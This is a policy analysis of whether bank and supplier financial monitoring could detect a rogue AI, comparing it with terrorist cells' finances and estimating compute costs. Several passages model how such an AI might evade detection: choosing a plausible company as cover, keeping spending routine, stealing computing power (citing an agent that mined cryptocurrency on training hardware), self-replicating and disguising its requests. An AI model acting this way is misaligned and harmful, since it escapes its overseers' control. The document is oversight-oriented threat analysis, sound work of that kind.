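# Detecting a misaligned AI through its finances: where the comparison with terrorist financing fails

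## How financial monitoring works and why AI is compared with terrorist financing

Financial monitoring is the system banks and governments use to look for crime in payment records. In the United States, it goes back to the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970. Internationally, the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets standards that more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to apply. Under those standards, banks must identify their customers, monitor their accounts and report suspicious activity. Governments built most of this system to fight money laundering and extended it to terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001.

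Some writers want to apply financial monitoring to AI systems that act against their developers' wishes and need money to do so. Denton (2025), in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a personal view on a blog for Bank of England staff, takes anti-money-laundering and sanctions controls as a model for supervising AI systems that make payments. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, note that banks are used as a control point against terrorist financing and worry that cryptocurrency offers no equivalent. Terrorism is the natural precedent because it also involves hidden actors who spend money on a plan, but it is a discouraging one if monitoring has seldom found terrorists before they acted.

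### The misaligned AI actor and its need for money

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines a misaligned AI system as one that pursues unintended objectives. Such a system may be an AI agent, which carries out tasks with tools such as browsers, code and payment accounts. Much misalignment is trivial. Denton recalls a journalist whose AI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation. This agent had a principal (a person or firm that an agent acts for and that answers for it) who could see the bill.

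A misaligned AI actor, or rogue AI, is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and operators do not want, outside their control, and gathers resources to do so. The threat is serious but so far hypothetical, and no confirmed case of such a system financing itself over time is known. Evidence about the underlying abilities is mixed. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality of the evidence rather than a probability. The two studies they examined on autonomous replication, a system's ability to copy itself onto new machines, conflicted. Their evidence covers systems up to mid-2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, concluded that the systems available at the time posed no immediate risk of this kind. Later that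 year, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cited evidence that current systems use limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios.

The usual reason given for expecting a misaligned AI to seek money is instrumental convergence, the argument that a sufficiently goal-directed agent will tend to acquire resources because they help it reach whatever goal it has. Money is the most flexible resource. An AI that has left its developer's machines must find other processors to run on, which it could rent. It might also buy services such as software or advertising, and pay people for tasks that software cannot do alone. Denton notes that in 2023 OpenAI's model GPT-4 hired a worker through the website Taskrabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out.

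A rogue AI that stole computing power would need less money to rent it, and financial monitoring cannot detect activity that costs nothing. The rest of this report therefore considers only a rogue AI that pays for things.

### One payment through the monitoring chain

Suppose a rogue AI controls the bank account of a small American software company. A real person owns the company on paper. This month the account pays $6,000 to a hosting firm for rented servers. (The company and the sum are inventions for illustration.)

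The bank ran its identity check, known as know your customer (KYC), when the company opened the account. Staff verified the owner's documents against other sources and recorded what the company does and what payments to expect. This establishes that a certain person exists and has put their name to the account, but it cannot establish who or what will be giving the instructions a month later. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI agent security in commerce, notes that current rules on identity and money laundering assume human account holders. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025) cites an estimate that customer checks of all kinds account for about two-thirds of what firms spend on financial-crime compliance.

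The next check is name screening, in which software compares the company, its owner and the hosting firm with lists of sanctioned or suspected persons. A match can stop a payment before it leaves the bank, but screening only catches names already on a list. The software company therefore passes, as does a person preparing a first attack who is unknown to any government.

Transaction monitoring software then checks the payment and raises an alert if it matches a rule or departs from the customer's usual pattern. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that a council of US regulators writes for bank examiners, gives examples of such rules, including one that flags cash transactions of around $3,000 that add up to a large sum, say $30,000, over 15 days. More adaptive systems compare an account with its own past or with a group of similar customers.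 All of these systems use amounts, dates and counterparties but not the purpose of a payment, and renting servers is normal for a software company.

If the AI has run the account since the first day, its own habits define what is usual for that account. The FFIEC manual warns that monitoring based only on an account's history can mislead when the account has never behaved like others of its type. Comparing it with similar customers partly solves this problem. More fundamentally, *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Money Laundering Risks in the Banking System* (2023) states that these systems detect unusual patterns rather than criminal behaviour as such. A bank's software also does not normally have access to the same customer's activity at other banks.

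Suppose the payment raises an alert anyway because the hosting bill has tripled since spring. A human reviewer then opens the customer file, searches the press and looks for an explanation. This step adds context, which can clear a payment as easily as incriminate it. For example, the bill may have risen because the company is growing and needs more servers. Most alerts concern innocent customers, so the reviewer has good reason to expect an ordinary explanation. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil, 2026) adds that the number of alerts and the opacity of newer detection models can constrain this review so much that the software's output largely determines the reviewer's decision in advance.

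If the explanation does not satisfy, the bank files a suspicious activity report, which tells the authorities that a transaction may involve crime. For transactions that add up to $5,000 or more, US rules require one when the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following:

- The money may be connected with illegal activity, terrorist financing included.
- Someone has designed the transaction to evade the reporting rules.
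- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for the customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation.

A rogue AI's transactions would most plausibly meet the test of unexplained activity, because that test does not require the bank to guess the crime. Banks also have no duty to confirm a crime. FFIEC leaves investigation to law enforcement and describes the decision to file as "an inherently subjective judgment". A bank can therefore be right to file a report but misidentify the cause of the activity. If it became suspicious of the software company, it would probably report possible fraud or an owner who could not account for the spending, because nothing in its records would show that a program was giving the orders.

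Banks send their reports to the financial intelligence unit, the national body that analyses them. In the United States this is FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. The unit's advantage is that it receives reports from many banks, so an analyst may notice that two unremarkable companies share an address. But it has little information about ordinary payments that no bank thought worth reporting, and it cannot pursue every report it receives. Axelsen and colleagues cite Danish figures for 2023, when fewer than half of more than 80,000 reports received any follow-up.

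The police come last in the chain. They can compel records from every bank involved, seize devices and question the owner, so they are the first with a realistic chance of learning that the owner does not run the company. They need a reason to start investigating, which can come from a suspicious activity report, an informer or a warning from an AI developer. US regulators acknowledge in the FFIEC manual that no bank can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction that passes through it.

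### Flagging a stranger and tracing a suspect

Police also send information to banks when they already have a name and want the bank to look into it. In the United States, they can obtain a grand jury subpoena, send a National Security Letter (a written demand for records in counter-terrorism and counter-intelligence cases) or use section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act to ask banks across the country about named suspects. According to FFIEC, a bank that receives a subpoena should review the customer's account activity.

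The known name is a seed, meaning a person, account or device already under suspicion, from which investigators follow connections. Tracing from a seed is far easier than flagging a stranger in advance. An investigator with a suspect account can check whom it paid. To flag a stranger, a bank must pick one customer out of perhaps millions from behaviour alone, without a tip that there is anything to find.

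Tracing a terrorist cell's spending after an attack and detecting the cell beforehand use the same records, so the two tasks are easy to confuse. After an attack, investigators can connect a van hire and a cash withdrawal because they know the plot. A week earlier, the same two transactions looked like a great many others. Police can reconstruct a cell's spending in detail, but this is weak evidence that a bank could have noticed the cell. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, hopes that AI tools will make efforts to counter terrorist financing proactive rather than reactive, which implies that they have been largely reactive so far.

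*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) cautions that containment may be ineffective once an AI system has gained significant control over resources undetected. A rogue AI therefore needs to be flagged before it reaches that point.

A developer might discover that a model has escaped and know one server or account that it used. Investigators could then begin tracing early, from a good starting point. But this depends on the developer noticing the escape, and Somani and colleagues report that detection already relies on developers' own testing and monitoring, with little independent checking. Financial monitoring would add most where those methods had failed, but investigators would then have no such starting point.

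### The argument by analogy

Denton argues for using the financial system mainly as a means of control. Payments pass through a small number of banks, card networks and exchanges that can observe and block them, so withdrawing access could work as a kind of off-switch. He adds that even imperfect enforcement can impose useful friction. That may well be right for AI agents whose principals register them, since a regulator can cap their spending without suspecting any of them. But a rogue AI using a human customer's account would not appear on the register, so someone would have to identify the account before it could be closed.

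So the off-switch depends on detection, and on detection the terrorist precedent supports an argument against relying on banks:

1. Terrorist cells are hidden and purposeful, and they need money.
2. Financial monitoring rarely finds them first, before an informer, an intercepted message or the attack itself reveals them.
3. A rogue AI is like a terrorist cell in the relevant respects.
4. Therefore financial monitoring would rarely find a rogue AI first.

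A terrorist cell here means a small group, or one person, preparing an attack. Large organisations with a treasury, payrolls and regular donors leave a different financial trail, so evidence about them does not apply to cells.

A plausible mechanism supports the claim that financial monitoring is rarely the first to detect a terrorist plot. An article in The Jerusalem Post contrasts terrorist financing with money laundering. A laundering inquiry usually looks at where money came from, whereas a terrorist's money often has a lawful source and only its destination links it to terrorism. Small, ordinary payments then blend into routine banking until a late stage. This explains why detection would be hard, but only the record of actual plots can show how often banks have been the first to detect one.

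The argument depends mostly on the claim that a rogue AI resembles a terrorist cell, and part of that claim is easy to accept for one kind of rogue AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes adversarial loss of control, where a system intentionally undermines human control, from accidental loss of control, where, for instance, many systems interact too fast for anyone to supervise. An adversarial system would have a motive to hide, as a terrorist cell does, but the analogy does not apply to accidental loss of control, which involves no such motive.

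Yet being hidden, purposeful and in need of money cannot be all that "relevant" means. The description fits a drug trafficker equally well, and a tax evader. What matters is whatever causes monitoring to miss terrorist cells, and whether a rogue AI would share it. If cells escape notice because they spend very little, an AI that spent heavily would not inherit their protection. The comparison can also fail in the other direction, if an AI lacked some weakness that has given cells away. Six points decide the matter:

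- Amount: how much a rogue AI would have to spend, and whether that sum would look strange in the account that paid it.
- Source: whether its income would come from crime or from work that customers willingly pay for.
- Links: whether any payment would connect it to a person or group already under suspicion.
- Speed: how quickly it could raise and spend money, compared with the weeks that a report can take.
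- Accounts: how many it would use, and whose names would be on them.
- Machine behaviour: whether software leaves marks in payment records that a human customer does not, and whether those marks still mean anything once ordinary firms let AI agents pay their bills.

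## What terrorist cells look like in bank records

The argument from terrorism needs to explain why banks miss terrorist cells. One explanation is that the cells' finances look normal. *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (Oftedal 2015), a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, used court documents and press reports to reconstruct how 40 cells in Western Europe raised, moved and spent money between 1994 and 2013. Oftedal already knew who the suspects were, but she still found their finances "remarkably ordinary".

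The 40 cells are the best documented of a larger group. Petter Nesser, whose chronologies of jihadi terrorism Oftedal used, counted 110 cells behind 123 plots in Western Europe over those years. Oftedal kept only the cells whose plots had a known jihadi perpetrator, an identified target and solid evidence, such as bomb materials or a suicide note. Most of the 70 cells she left out had less developed plans, so including them might well have lowered the typical cost.

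### What the plots cost

Of the 40 plots, three quarters cost less than $10,000 and half cost between $1,000 and $10,000. Three cost under $100. The attackers who spent the least used knives or other simple weapons. Only three plots cost more than $20,000: the Madrid train bombings of 2004, a bombing campaign in France in 1995 and 1996, and a plan to bomb the Strasbourg Christmas market in 2000.

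These estimates cover travel, training, weapons, bomb materials, vehicles and rent for places to store or build bombs, but not the cell members' food and lodging. Where the authorities stopped a plot, Oftedal counted only what the cell had spent by then, so some plots would have cost more if they had gone ahead. The plots under $10,000 include three that ended before the cell had spent anything. Excluding those three, and two others whose cost she could not estimate, 27 of the remaining 35 plots (77%) still cost less than $10,000.

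The US examiners' manual uses the example of $30,000 in cash over 15 days. At least 35 of the 38 plots with a cost estimate cost less than $30,000 in total.

Some cells spent little because they were short of money. Oftedal found explicit references to a shortage in almost a third of the cases. In an intercepted phone call, a member of one cell who was in Sarajevo to buy weapons and explosives told acquaintances that they needed more money. The small sums therefore partly reflect poverty, and are weaker evidence than they might seem that the cells were skilled at staying under banks' thresholds.

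### Where the money came from

Of the 40 cells, 73% had at least some lawful income and 38% had income from crime. These groups overlap because many cells drew on several sources. The most common source was members' own salaries, welfare payments and savings, which 58% of the cells used. About 25% had support from an international organisation such as al-Qaida, though this figure includes some cells with strong ties but no documented payment. Only two cells used money connected with Islamic charities, which had attracted much of the attention in earlier writing on the subject.

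Almost half of the cells (19 of 40) were entirely self-financed, meaning that Oftedal found no evidence of outside money. Self-financing includes robbery and drug dealing as well as wages. Only two cells relied entirely on outside support, and most of the rest combined it with their own income.

Outside supporters often handed over cash in person, where no bank could observe it. At least nine cells also sent or received money through transfer businesses, mainly Western Union, and several used ordinary bank transfers. Oftedal found no use of hawala, an informal system in which brokers move value outside the banks, though she notes that such transfers are hard to detect and may be missing from her sources.

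Cells became more likely over time to pay for everything themselves. None did from 1994 to 2001, compared with 44% from 2002 to 2007 and 61% from 2008 to 2013. The figure for the earliest period is uncertain because it covers only a handful of cells, but the later rise fits a wider move towards local cells acting without central leadership.

Oftedal thinks stricter financial controls after 2001 are a likely cause of this change, because they made it harder for al-Qaida and its affiliates to send money to local cells. She can show only that the two changes coincided. If she is right, the controls hampered terrorists by cutting cells off from outside money rather than by finding them. The cells that remained were harder to detect.

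It is less clear whether crime has also become a more important source. Oftedal saw no evidence of an increase up to 2013. In *Criminal Pasts, Terrorist Futures*, Basra and Neumann (2016) argued that the role of criminals in European jihadism had since become more pronounced and visible, but they had no reliable statistics on the size of the change.

### How one cell paid for its attack

The cell that the press called the Doctor Cell shows how little evidence a bank has. In June 2007 two men living in Scotland left two car bombs in London, but neither exploded. The next day they drove a car into the terminal at Glasgow airport. Bilal Abdulla was a junior doctor at a Scottish hospital, and Kafeel Ahmed was an engineer.

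Abdulla's salary and savings paid for most of the plot. Junior doctors of his grade typically earned between £1,700 and £2,500 a month. Another doctor gave him £1,300 in cash. That doctor said it was a loan and that he had not known its purpose, and a court later acquitted him. Between April and June the group had about £12,000 available.

The first known sign of a plan is an online message from February 2007, but the spending began only at the end of April, about two months before the attack. The men rented a house to build the bombs in, for an estimated £2,000 over three months. In the first half of June they bought five used cars from five different sellers for £3,450. They bought petrol, nails, gas canisters and other parts in more than 20 visits to shops in various cities. According to Oftedal, the total was probably £7,000 to £8,000.

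The men paid for most of this in cash, so the bank's records would have shown a hospital salary, some ordinary spending and cash withdrawals, but not what the cash bought. Ahmed sometimes withdrew money with Abdulla's card, but the bank would have seen only the correct PIN. As a precaution, the men also avoided large withdrawals and bank transfers between themselves. Oftedal judged that none of the cell's financial activities were inherently suspicious.

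This cell could fund itself more easily than most because two of its members had secure professional jobs, which is rare. It still ran short of money and needed help to buy the cars. A poorer cell might have had to borrow or steal, which creates other chances of discovery.

### Self-financed cells carried out more attacks

The result most relevant to detection is that 53% of entirely self-financed cells carried out their attack, compared with 21% of cells with some outside support.

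With 19 cells in each group, those percentages mean 10 cells against 4. If funding made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide about one time in eleven (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). The gap is therefore suggestive, but not strong evidence on its own.

One explanation is that outside money exposes a cell by connecting it to known terrorists. Oftedal considers this probable. But self-financed cells also differed from the others in ways that have nothing to do with bank records:

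- They were generally smaller, so fewer people could make a mistake or talk to an informer.
- Their plots were simpler and cheaper. Six of the seven plots that cost between nothing and $1,000, leaving aside those stopped before any spending, were self-financed, and none of the plots above $20,000 were.
- They less often included someone who had trained or fought abroad. Nine of the ten cells with support from an international organisation had such a member, and foreign training can attract the attention of intelligence services by itself.

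Any of these could explain the gap. Separating them would require comparing self-financed and supported cells of similar size with similar plans, and 40 cells are too few for that. The period also matters, because self-financed cells are concentrated in the later years, when both terrorists and police had changed their methods.

Cells involved in crime carried out their attacks as often as the others, even though robbery or drug dealing might be expected to draw police attention. The police knew that Mohammed Merah, whose attacks in France Oftedal also studied, had a criminal background and jihadi contacts. According to a European Parliament report that she cites, they considered the combination too peculiar to be a threat.

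When a plot fails, the authorities may have found the cell without help from banks. In December 2010, police arrested members of a cell in Sweden and Denmark who planned to attack the newspaper Jyllands-Posten in Copenhagen. One member had earlier sent about $1,300 to Pakistan through Western Union, and another was carrying $20,000 in cash when the police caught him. But the security services had been watching the group for months and listening to its calls. Police found the receipt for the transfer in the sender's flat, and bank records later helped to convict members of the cell.

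### Attacks since 2015

*A New Normal* (Reimer and Redhead, 2021), a newer study for the British defence think tank RUSI, reviewed 106 cases from January 2015 to November 2020 in 14 European countries. All involved what the study calls self-activating terrorists, who control the planning and execution of their own attacks even if others inspire them. The sample includes far-right attackers as well as jihadis.

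Too little information is public for Reimer and Redhead to calculate how often each source of money occurred, and they give sums for individual cases rather than a cost for every plot. But the weapons used suggest that attacks have stayed cheap. The main weapon was a knife or other edged weapon in 40% of cases, a homemade bomb in 20%, a vehicle in 12% and a firearm in 12%. The money again came mainly from wages, loans, benefits and the sale of possessions, though some attackers also sold drugs or committed robbery. In a study by Bart Schuurman and colleagues of 55 lone actors in Europe and North America, which Reimer and Redhead cite, only 13% had tried to get outside funding.

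They disagree most with the idea that cheap attacks are financially invisible. They describe "burst activity", a sudden change in someone's finances shortly before an attack. Before he drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice in July 2016, Mohamed Lahouaiej-Bouhlel sold his car for €3,000, made four cash withdrawals of around €2,000 and went €200 into overdraft. Amedy Coulibaly, who carried out shootings in and around Paris in January 2015, applied for several loans in a short time. He used false documents to get one for €6,000, and gave up his right to cancel it so that the money would arrive in eight days instead of 14.

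More ambitious plans left more traces. The brothers behind the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing prepared for about four months. They used their mother's bank account, which at times received more than £500 a week in benefits, and bought chemicals through an Amazon account in a false name. One of them had accounts with at least two banks and paid for some of his last purchases with his own debit card.

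Many people sell a car, overdraw an account or apply for several loans because they are moving house or have lost a job, so these traces would be more useful to an investigator with a seed than to a bank without one. Reimer and Redhead studied only attackers, so we cannot tell from their cases how often innocent customers do the same things. They accept that the traces will probably remain difficult to identify under present arrangements and expect them to be most useful when combined with other intelligence.

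Useful evidence can also appear too late for a bank to act on it. Oftedal noticed that some plotters settled their affairs shortly before a planned attack. Members of the Swedish cell emptied their accounts just before leaving for Copenhagen, and Roshonara Choudhry repaid her student loan on the day she tried to kill a British member of parliament in 2010. Oftedal suggests that such behaviour could be a warning sign in people already under suspicion. For anyone else, a bank would have had only hours or days to notice it, understand it and reach the police.

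In July 2025, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF, 2025) similarly reported that the threat from lone individuals was rising and that self-financed cells were playing a larger role. The lone individuals were often young and relied on very small sums from lawful sources and petty crime, and on methods that use gaming and social media. For attacks with racial, ethnic or political motives, FATF listed the small scale and low visibility of the preparations among the obstacles to tracing money. The assessment draws on contributions from more than 80 jurisdictions and over 840 submissions, so it is broader than either European study, but it describes trends without measuring them.

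FATF also found serious deficiencies in investigating, prosecuting and convicting people for terrorist financing in 69% of the jurisdictions that it and its regional partners had assessed. Some of the failure to stop terrorist financing therefore lies with police and courts rather than banks, though the figure does not measure how well banks detect terrorists.

### A year of complete bank records

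Court documents and news reports mainly record payments that someone later found relevant. *The Hand that Feeds the Salafist* (2019) comes closer to what a bank sees. It uses all the bank transactions that 131 people made in the year before they left the Netherlands to join jihadi groups abroad. There were more than 60,000 transactions, or about nine per person per week.

Only 5% of the travellers were financially independent, which the study defines as earning enough from work without claiming government assistance or running up debts. The share is low largely because almost half were under 23 or received student grants, and the finances of this group were similar to those of ordinary students. Older travellers stood out more, since only 9% of them were independent, but many adults with no connection to terrorism also have low incomes and rely on benefits.

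The study is limited as evidence about attack cells because its subjects were travellers, who had no need to buy bomb parts or hire a van for an attack at home. Its main result also concerns income and dependence on the state, so some pattern in the individual payments might still have distinguished the travellers from other young people. Even so, the study gives some reason to doubt that a bank with a full view of an account would find a future jihadi's finances obviously strange.

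According to NL Times' *Dutch banks asked to help ferret out suspected jihadists* (2016), the Dutch financial intelligence unit gave the country's four largest banks a list of suspects' names to check, rather than relying on the banks to find suspects unaided. This fits Oftedal's conclusion that the transactions of self-financed cells are unlikely to raise an alarm unless the members are already under surveillance for another reason.

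### Large organisations are different

Large terrorist organisations have to support themselves between attacks, and may pay for recruitment, training camps, bribes, food, salaries and sometimes pensions. Oftedal cites a CIA estimate that al-Qaida needed about $30 million a year before September 2001, and reports that Islamic State took in millions of dollars a month from oil, ransoms and extortion. Estimates suggest that attacks sometimes account for only about a tenth of such an organisation's budget, though Oftedal thinks the share is likely to vary with the organisation's size and aims. The attacks of 11 September 2001, which al-Qaida planned and funded, were an exception to the pattern of cheap plots.

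The European cells had small budgets partly because they received help that never passed through their accounts. Some used training camps and propaganda that larger organisations had already paid for, and many members lived with relatives or accomplices. If the cells had needed to provide all this themselves, they would have spent more and perhaps been easier to notice.

The following table profiles a small European cell on the six points of comparison. The evidence is strongest for amount and source, where Oftedal counted cases, and weaker for speed and accounts, where it is mostly individual examples.

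| Point of comparison | Profile of a terrorist cell | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Usually under $10,000 for the whole plot, excluding living costs | 30 of 40 plots in Oftedal |
| Source | Mostly wages, benefits, savings and loans, sometimes with petty crime | Lawful income in 73% of cells and criminal income in 38% in Oftedal; similar sources in Reimer and Redhead |
| Links | Often no known payment from outside the cell; about a quarter had support from an international organisation | 19 of 40 cells entirely self-financed in Oftedal |
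| Speed | Spending over weeks or a few months, often with a burst near the end | About two weeks before the Nice attack, two months for the Doctor Cell and four months for Manchester |
| Accounts | A few accounts belonging to members or relatives, with much of the spending in cash | Individual cases in Oftedal and Reimer and Redhead |
| Machine behaviour | None to look for, because people gave the payment instructions themselves | The attackers in these cases were human customers |

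## How much money an AI would need and what it would buy

A terrorist cell in Western Europe usually needed less than $10,000 for its whole plot. A rogue AI on rented processors would owe money for every hour it kept running, so its bill would grow for as long as it survived. The running cost is:

servers × processors per server × price per processor-hour × hours

At an assumed price of $3 per processor-hour, one server with eight AI processors costs $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month and $210,000 a year. That server is the small case. A middle case of 100 servers would cost $21 million a year, and a large case of 10,000 would cost $2.1 billion. These sizes are illustrative, not forecasts.

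### Prices in late 2026

The assumed price is close to the market rate for an older chip. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, at $2.95 an hour in late November. Nvidia's later models cost two to four times as much. The table below shows the results recalculated with those prices.

| Processor | Price per hour | One server, per month | Small case, per year | Middle case, per year | Large case, per year |
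|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | $17,200 | $207,000 | $20.7 million | $2.07 billion |
| H200 | $6.88 | $40,200 | $482,000 | $48.2 million | $4.82 billion |
| B200 | $9.52 | $55,600 | $667,000 | $66.7 million | $6.67 billion |
| B300 | $10.85 | $63,400 | $760,000 | $76.0 million | $7.60 billion |

The price of renting the same chip also varies with the seller and the contract. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of completed H100 rentals, which stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, with a median advertised price of $3.53. The two measures use different data, and the index gives more weight to high-volume rentals. A new customer would more likely pay the advertised price. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists rates from $1.49 on the marketplace Vast.ai to $6.98 on Microsoft's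 Azure. At those rates, the small case costs between $104,000 and $489,000 a year, so the $207,000 estimate could be off by a factor of about two in either direction.

### How many servers a large model needs

The small case assumes that the AI fits on one server. While a model runs, its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) normally have to sit in the processors' memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 640. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it needs two servers. Compressing each parameter to half a byte shrinks the model to 250 gigabytes, which fits on one server, but usually reduces its quality somewhat.

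Developers generally do not publish the size of their largest commercial models. A model with ten trillion parameters would take up 5,000 gigabytes even after that compression, which would nearly fill eight servers and leave little memory for the work itself. Allowing 10 to 20 servers seems reasonable, and at the H100 price they would cost $2.1 million to $4.1 million a year. One running copy can handle many tasks at once, so this price covers the work of more than a single worker. It is roughly the minimum cost of keeping such a model running, and each year would cost more than 200 times a typical cell's budget. The middle case would have room for five to ten copies.

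The minimum a rogue AI would have to spend depends heavily on which model it is. A compact model could keep running on the small-case budget, but a frontier model probably could not.

### Agents that pay by use

An AI can avoid paying for whole servers by using a model that runs on someone else's. Developers charge for access to their models by the amount of text processed, and many customers share the same processors, so each pays for only a fraction of the processors' time.

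*Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 essay, describes how a rogue agent might replicate while relying on a hosted model. Its main example is OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model work as an agent over long periods. OpenClaw agents differ only in a few text files that define their personalities and total about 50 kilobytes. To replicate, an agent copies its files to a new server, installs the same free software there and starts a second instance, which also sends its requests to a hosted model. Copying the files takes about a second. A large model's parameters take up at least a million times as much space as these files, and some developers have begun to guard against anyone copying them out.

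Hosting might cost such an agent nothing, because several firms offer small servers for free. The agent might also have access to its owner's money. In one harmless example from the essay, a user named Alice tells her agent to copy itself, and it rents a server with her login while she sleeps. Alice's bank would see a real customer paying for an ordinary service, whether or not she had asked for the copy.

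The essay gives no costs, but suppose an agent spends $20 a day on model access. That is about $600 a month, and $10,000 would keep it running for 500 days. Judged by amount alone, this kind of AI would be as hard to notice as a terrorist cell. It might be harder, since a small monthly charge from a software supplier is more routine than a burst of cash withdrawals.

The low cost comes with dependence on the company that runs the model, which handles every request the agent makes and can refuse to serve it. According to the essay, an agent could switch to another provider or disguise its requests, and openly available models will make switching easier. But a model whose developer has stopped serving it could keep running this way only if its parameters were public or another host had a copy.

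Running a thousand copies at $20 a day each would cost $7.3 million a year, though each might pay from a different account. The essay rates the likely harm as closer to that of computer viruses than to that of an escaped frontier model, so for now the AI that is cheapest to run is also less dangerous.

### Computing power that costs the AI nothing

An AI that steals computing power doesn't have to pay for it. It might divert processors that its developer already owns, as an experimental agent called ROME did when it used training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. It might also break into a company's cloud account and run there.

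If an AI steals computing power by using a victim's account, the victim pays for it. One extra H100 server adds about $570 a day to the victim's bill, which a small firm would probably notice when the invoice arrived and a large one might not. The victim's accounts department is better placed than any bank to catch the AI, because the bank sees only a genuine customer paying its usual supplier. An AI could also steal some of its computing power and buy the rest, so low spending by the AI would not prove that it was small.

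### Reporting thresholds

The size of a transaction matters to a bank partly because some legal duties depend on it. US banks, for example, have long had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. This rule has little bearing on a rogue AI, because software can't handle cash and hosting firms take cards, bank transfers and sometimes cryptocurrency. It also has little bearing on most terrorist cells, which use cash but never had $10,000 to withdraw.

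The $5,000 threshold for suspicious activity reports, by contrast, matters only once a bank has reason to be suspicious. One H100 server costs more than $5,000 after nine days, so any of the three cases would soon be large enough to report. The agent that spends $600 a month would take more than eight months to spend that much. A bank can report smaller sums voluntarily, but it has little reason to look for them.

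These duties may change. According to Debevoise's *Treasury’s 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026), FinCEN and the federal banking agencies this year proposed new requirements for banks' programmes against money laundering and terrorist financing. They also proposed customer-identification and sanctions rules for issuers of payment stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency. The stablecoin proposals matter more here because an AI might prefer to pay in a currency it can hold without a bank account.

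### When a large sum is ordinary

When a bank compares a rogue AI's account with those of similar customers, it should use businesses that rent computers. In the small case, the AI would spend about as much as it costs to employ one software engineer in the United States. A software company with sales of $2 million a year could spend that much on servers, about a tenth of its revenue, without looking odd. The same spending would look strange in the account of a hairdresser or a pensioner, but an AI that chose its cover sensibly would avoid posing as either.

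The middle case, with 800 processors, is too expensive for most small firms but modest by the standards of the industry. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a US export control that the government never enforced, would have let suppliers ship a limited amount of computing power to each customer every year without a licence. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the White House described this allowance as roughly 1,700 advanced processors. That is more than twice the middle case, and the rule treated it as a low-volume order. Buying chips is not the same as renting them, but the comparison suggests that officials did not regard 800 processors as remarkable.

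In the middle case, a bank would have more reason to question the company itself than the size of its payments. A payment of $1.7 million a month is normal for an AI start-up with investors, staff and a product, but hard to explain for a company with one director and no website. A reviewer could notice that difference without suspecting that an AI was involved.

Only the large case would stand out by its size alone. Renting its 80,000 processors would cost at least $172 million a month, and few companies rent on that scale. Some companies do spend such sums. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports Elon Musk's statement that SpaceX had secured $40 billion in debt to buy processors and expand its data centres, which is about twenty times the yearly cost of the large case. But companies that spend this much are well known to their banks, lenders and suppliers, so a newcomer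 would face questions from all of them.

A shortage of processors would expose an AI buyer to more questions. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in early 2026 that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of processor. A customer who wants tens of thousands of them has to negotiate contracts, probably in person and months ahead. An AI could hire people to negotiate for it, but they would learn a good deal about their employer.

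### A few suppliers in place of many shops

Terrorist cells and rogue AIs also differ in what they buy. The Doctor Cell spread its purchases so widely that no seller saw more than a small part of the plot, and almost everything it bought has a common household use. Checking the buyers would have required the help of thousands of shops.

Most of an AI's money would go to computing suppliers, which are far fewer than the shops a terrorist cell can use. The October sample of advertised H100 prices covered 34 providers. A cell can also stop buying once it has what it needs, but an AI would have to keep paying because it would stop running if it stopped renting.

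Unlike a bank, a supplier also knows how many processors the customer uses, for how many hours, and from which internet addresses the customer logs in. It can see that a company with one employee has kept 800 processors busy through every night and weekend. Supplier checks have a precedent in counter-terrorism too, where European law requires sellers of certain bomb ingredients to report suspicious purchases.

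The analogy with bomb ingredients is imperfect because most people who rent AI processors run language models around the clock, while few people want large amounts of concentrated hydrogen peroxide at home. *Personality Self-Replicators* proposes that hosting firms look for servers that call model providers frequently and then watch those servers for dangerous behaviour, but it says that telling acceptable agents from unacceptable ones may become very difficult. A supplier would therefore start with far fewer suspects than a bank, but it would still need a reason to pick one of them.

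### Rules for checking computing customers

Some suppliers rent eight-processor servers with minimal or no identity checks. The United States has tried twice to change this, mainly out of concern about foreign governments, companies and hackers rather than rogue AI.

The first attempt is a rule that the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed in January 2024, following a 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity. US firms that rent out computing infrastructure would have to verify the identity of foreign customers when they open an account and while they keep it. The proposal would also require the firms to monitor and report, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). This would give computing suppliers a system much like the one banks already run.

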